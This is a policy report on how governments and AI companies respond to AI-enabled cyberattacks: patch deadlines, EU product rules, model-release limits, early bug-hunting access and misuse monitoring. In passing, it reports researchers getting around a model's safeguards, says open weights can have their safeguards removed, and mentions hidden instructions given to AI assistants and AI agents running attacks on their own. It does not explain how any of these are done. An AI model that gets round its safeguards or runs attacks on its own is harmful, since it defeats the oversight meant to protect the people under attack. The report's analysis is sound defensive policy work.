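Governments can do things that a hospital can't do for itself, such as making a manufacturer keep issuing fixes for a scanner, arresting a ransomware gang or deciding who may use the newest AI models. They also have an economic reason to act. Murphy and Stone point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a company that loses its customers' data is rarely liable for their losses, so it may sensibly spend too little on security. Suppose a company expects to lose $200,000 a year to intrusions and its customers expect to lose another $1 million. By Gordon and Loeb's rule, the company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on security, or $74,000 a year. If it also had to bear its customers' losses, the limit would be about $444,000.

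### Deadlines for fixing flaws

In June 2026 CISA changed how quickly US civilian agencies must fix the flaws in its KEV catalogue. Since 2021 the usual deadline for a newly listed flaw had been two or three weeks. Under Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June (CISA, 2026), agencies now consider whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether exploiting it would give the attacker total or only partial control.

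If every answer indicates the highest danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, and some flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply.

How hard this is for an agency will depend on its current practices. Tenable thinks organisations that continuously track their machines and rank flaws by risk are well placed to apply the four questions. Those that rely on periodic scans and general severity scores will need to change much more.

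In the urgent cases, agencies must also check whether someone broke in before they applied the patch. CISA's reason, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, is that patching generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

Attackers could reach machines before these deadlines, just as they could before a company's own scheduled patches. If AI cut their average time to reach an exposed machine from ten days to two, and the chance of reaching each remaining machine was the same from day to day, they would reach 78% of machines within three days, slightly more than the 75% they previously reached within 14 days.

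The directive also has gaps. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), note that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or flaws that have no patch. They call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The directive doesn't apply to private companies, though agencies may write its terms into contracts. It would also do little to stop attackers from giving AI assistants hidden instructions.

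### Duties on manufacturers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, addresses products that their makers have stopped fixing. It will require makers of most products with digital components to provide security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

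Under the timetable fixed in 2024, the Act has required makers since 11 September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027 and cover products sold from then on. If Europeans replace their routers at a steady rate every eight years, these duties will cover only about one router in eight by the end of 2028. The Act is probably the best long-term answer to ten-year-old flaws, but it will barely affect the mix of attacks in the next two years.

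The Act could also help if AI creates new ways to break into systems, because an AI assistant sold as software is a digital product and its maker will have to assess its risks. But the Act largely leaves pure online services to other laws. No maker can yet promise complete protection against hidden instructions, so regulators would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

### Help for small organisations, and police action

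Many schools and hospitals know what they should do to protect themselves but can't afford it. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission offered American schools and libraries $200 million for cybersecurity and received applications for about $3.7 billion. In 2025 the federal government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given state and local bodies free warnings and security tools. The Center for Internet Security, which runs it, then began charging members.

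Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register, agencies are to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools may include the most capable AI models "where appropriate". But a rural hospital with one IT worker has little use for a model that lists 500 flaws. It would gain more from a shared team that installs the fixes, watches for intruders at night and sets limits on any AI agents the hospital uses. Such a team would be useful whether AI-enabled attacks replace conventional intrusions or add to them.

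Police action has had uneven effects. British, American and other police seized the servers of LockBit, then the leading ransomware gang, in February 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay. In May 2025 Microsoft and the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that criminals rented and that Microsoft had found on about 394,000 Windows computers in two months. Lumma was active again within weeks.

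The June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). AI may make these prosecutions harder. Rented malware services like Lumma put many attackers on one set of servers, so a single seizure can disrupt them all. If criminals write their own tools with AI, police will have fewer such targets. Investigators also identify culprits by human habits, such as reusing code, that AI-written malware may not show. Gangs will still have to launder their money, though, so pressure on payment channels should work against both old and new methods.

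### Limits on the most capable models

The June order came after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order asks AI companies to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Officials use classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The review is voluntary, and the order does not create a licensing requirement.

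Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step. Anthropic had just released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

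The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Every weaker model Anthropic tested could produce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little in this case.

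At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, then received approval for a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to compulsory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in August, but it was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare. Conner wrote both pieces, and the Center is a progressive think tank that opposes Trump. The secrecy is not in doubt, though. The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

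A 30-day review gives defenders little time. The median organisation that Verizon studied took 43 days to fix a KEV flaw on every affected machine, and during the review the government has the model while most of those organisations don't. The review would help more if officials used it to find the flaws that the model makes easy to exploit, and warned the software makers. The order's Treasury-led clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws is a possible route for this.

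If AI mostly speeds up old methods, attackers can do much of the work with models that are already public, and restricting the newest one delays them only a little. Restrictions would help more if a model had a rare and dangerous ability, such as breaking widely used encryption, because defenders might need months to replace what it could break.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start instead of denying a model to everyone. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. In October, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic merged the project with a scheme for vetted security workers and created three levels of access.

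Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The makers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, so volunteers did some of the work that Anthropic saved by automating the search.

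VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts 217 fixes, but the true number must be higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes in its own products, so outsiders can't tell how many fixes are missing.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 0.9% of all catalogued flaws, which would be about four out of 442. The difference between two and four could easily be due to chance, so the low count isn't a sign that the findings are trivial.

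Anthropic has not published about 30,000 of the findings, which protects the software for now. But if open models reach comparable ability in 2027, as the NCSC expects, attackers will be able to find many of the same flaws. Governments could use this time better by paying people to check reports and write fixes for widely used open-source software. If AI brings new kinds of attack, Glasswing will help less, since better code doesn't stop a help-desk worker from believing a cloned voice.

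### Monitoring by AI companies

AI companies can watch for misuse on their own services. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have filters that block requests such as ransomware development as they arrive. The company is also developing ways to detect agents that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. Monitoring reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

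If AI mainly speeds up old methods, monitoring how models are used makes attacks harder until attackers move to models they can run privately. If AI brings new methods, monitoring may give the earliest warning of them. Anthropic has promised to show the US government its threat reports before publishing them, and a law could require its competitors to do the same.

| Measure | If AI speeds up old methods | If AI brings new ones | State in early December 2026 |
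|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's patching deadlines | Strong, unless attackers outrun them | Weak | Compliance due 7 December |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Strong but slow | Some help with AI products | Main duties start December 2027 |
| Help for small organisations | Strong | Useful, if it includes staff | Part of the June order |
| Action against criminal services | Uneven | Useful against payment channels | AI-enabled crime a US priority |
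| Limits on model release | A short delay | Possibly vital in rare cases | Voluntary in name, rules unpublished |
| Early access for defenders | Strong if fixes follow | Weak beyond software flaws | Three levels of access |
| Monitoring by AI companies | Moderate | Strong as a warning | Largely up to each company |

Staff for small organisations, action against money laundering, and monitoring are worthwhile whether AI-enabled attacks displace conventional intrusion methods or add to them. So is paying to fix software flaws, because they will remain a major way in under any of the likely forecasts.

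### Models first, or basics first?

Some people would put model restrictions first because a published model can't be recalled. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Open-weight models trail the leading models by roughly four to seven months, so a government that waits for the first wave of attacks will act too late. Restricting a model also affects every attacker who would have used it, whereas a grant to a hospital protects only that hospital.

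The short lag is also the best argument against relying on restrictions. If a comparable open model arrives in six months, holding back an American one for a year gains at most six months. Restrictions may also slow developers who are behind if they learn from the output of released models, but nobody has a good measure of how much. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the limits risk slowing American innovation and helping Chinese rivals sell competing models. A government could try to restrict open weights directly, but Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that a series of court rulings has left Washington little legal room to do so.

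The case for putting basics first is that they address the entry methods behind most intrusions now, and probably in 2028, and that they protect the neglected organisations Murphy and Stone worry about. But governments have recommended the same basics for decades, and many organisations still patch late. Small amounts of help may also achieve little. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to favour the attacker. It favours the defender only at higher levels, when defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems first. By that logic, a government would do better to bring some hospitals up to a good standard than to give every hospital a little help.

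Basic security and restrictions on AI models compete less than they appear to, because basic security needs money while restrictions mostly need legal authority and a few expert officials. Most of the money should go to basic security, because the chance that new attacks displace old ones by 2028 is only about 5%, and restrictions would do little about passwords and phishing. But a sharp jump in capability is plausible enough that governments should be able to delay a model without having to improvise as the Commerce Department did in June. That episode also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Selected American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and others waited longer.

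There is surprisingly wide agreement that binding rules should replace improvisation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to court review. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the June order set up a workable structure and should have made it mandatory. A published standard for how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it would also help companies. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed judging ways around a model's safeguards by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first test.

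### Counting attacks properly

Governments are making these choices with figures that can't show whether AI-enabled attacks are adding to older ones or replacing them. Collecting better data would be cheap compared with most of the measures above.

Incident reports could record whether attackers used AI, at which stage, and on what evidence, such as instructions to a model left in the malware. "Unknown" should be an accepted answer. A yes-or-no question would have the same problem as the surveys, since victims usually can't tell. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. Few investigators can determine within 72 hours whether attackers used AI, so the follow-up reports would matter more.

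A government could keep a stable public count of entry methods by drawing 1,000 reported incidents at random each year and having the same team investigate them by the same rules. If exploited flaws caused 30% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, and a change of four points between years would be distinguishable from chance. The companies' figures differ from one another by far more than that. The sample would still miss unreported incidents, and the government would also have to publish an estimate of the total number of incidents, because shares alone can't show whether one method is displacing another or adding to it.

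AI companies could provide the missing data on attackers. Guru and colleagues reported the share of banned accounts that were medium risk or higher, but only for a selected subset. If every large provider published how many accounts it checked and how many it banned for hacking each quarter, outsiders could at least tell growth in misuse from better detection.

Guru and colleagues also want MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK for behaviour that links techniques together, such as an AI agent running a whole attack or choosing its own targets. They say they are discussing this with MITRE. The AI techniques that MITRE added in October may not be enough, because each technique describes a single action and not how several are linked. Defenders could see some of this behaviour in their own logs, for example thousands of failed attempts, seconds apart, through the night. But usually only the company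 running the model could see whether an AI or a person picked the target, so MITRE would need those companies to keep supplying evidence for the new categories.
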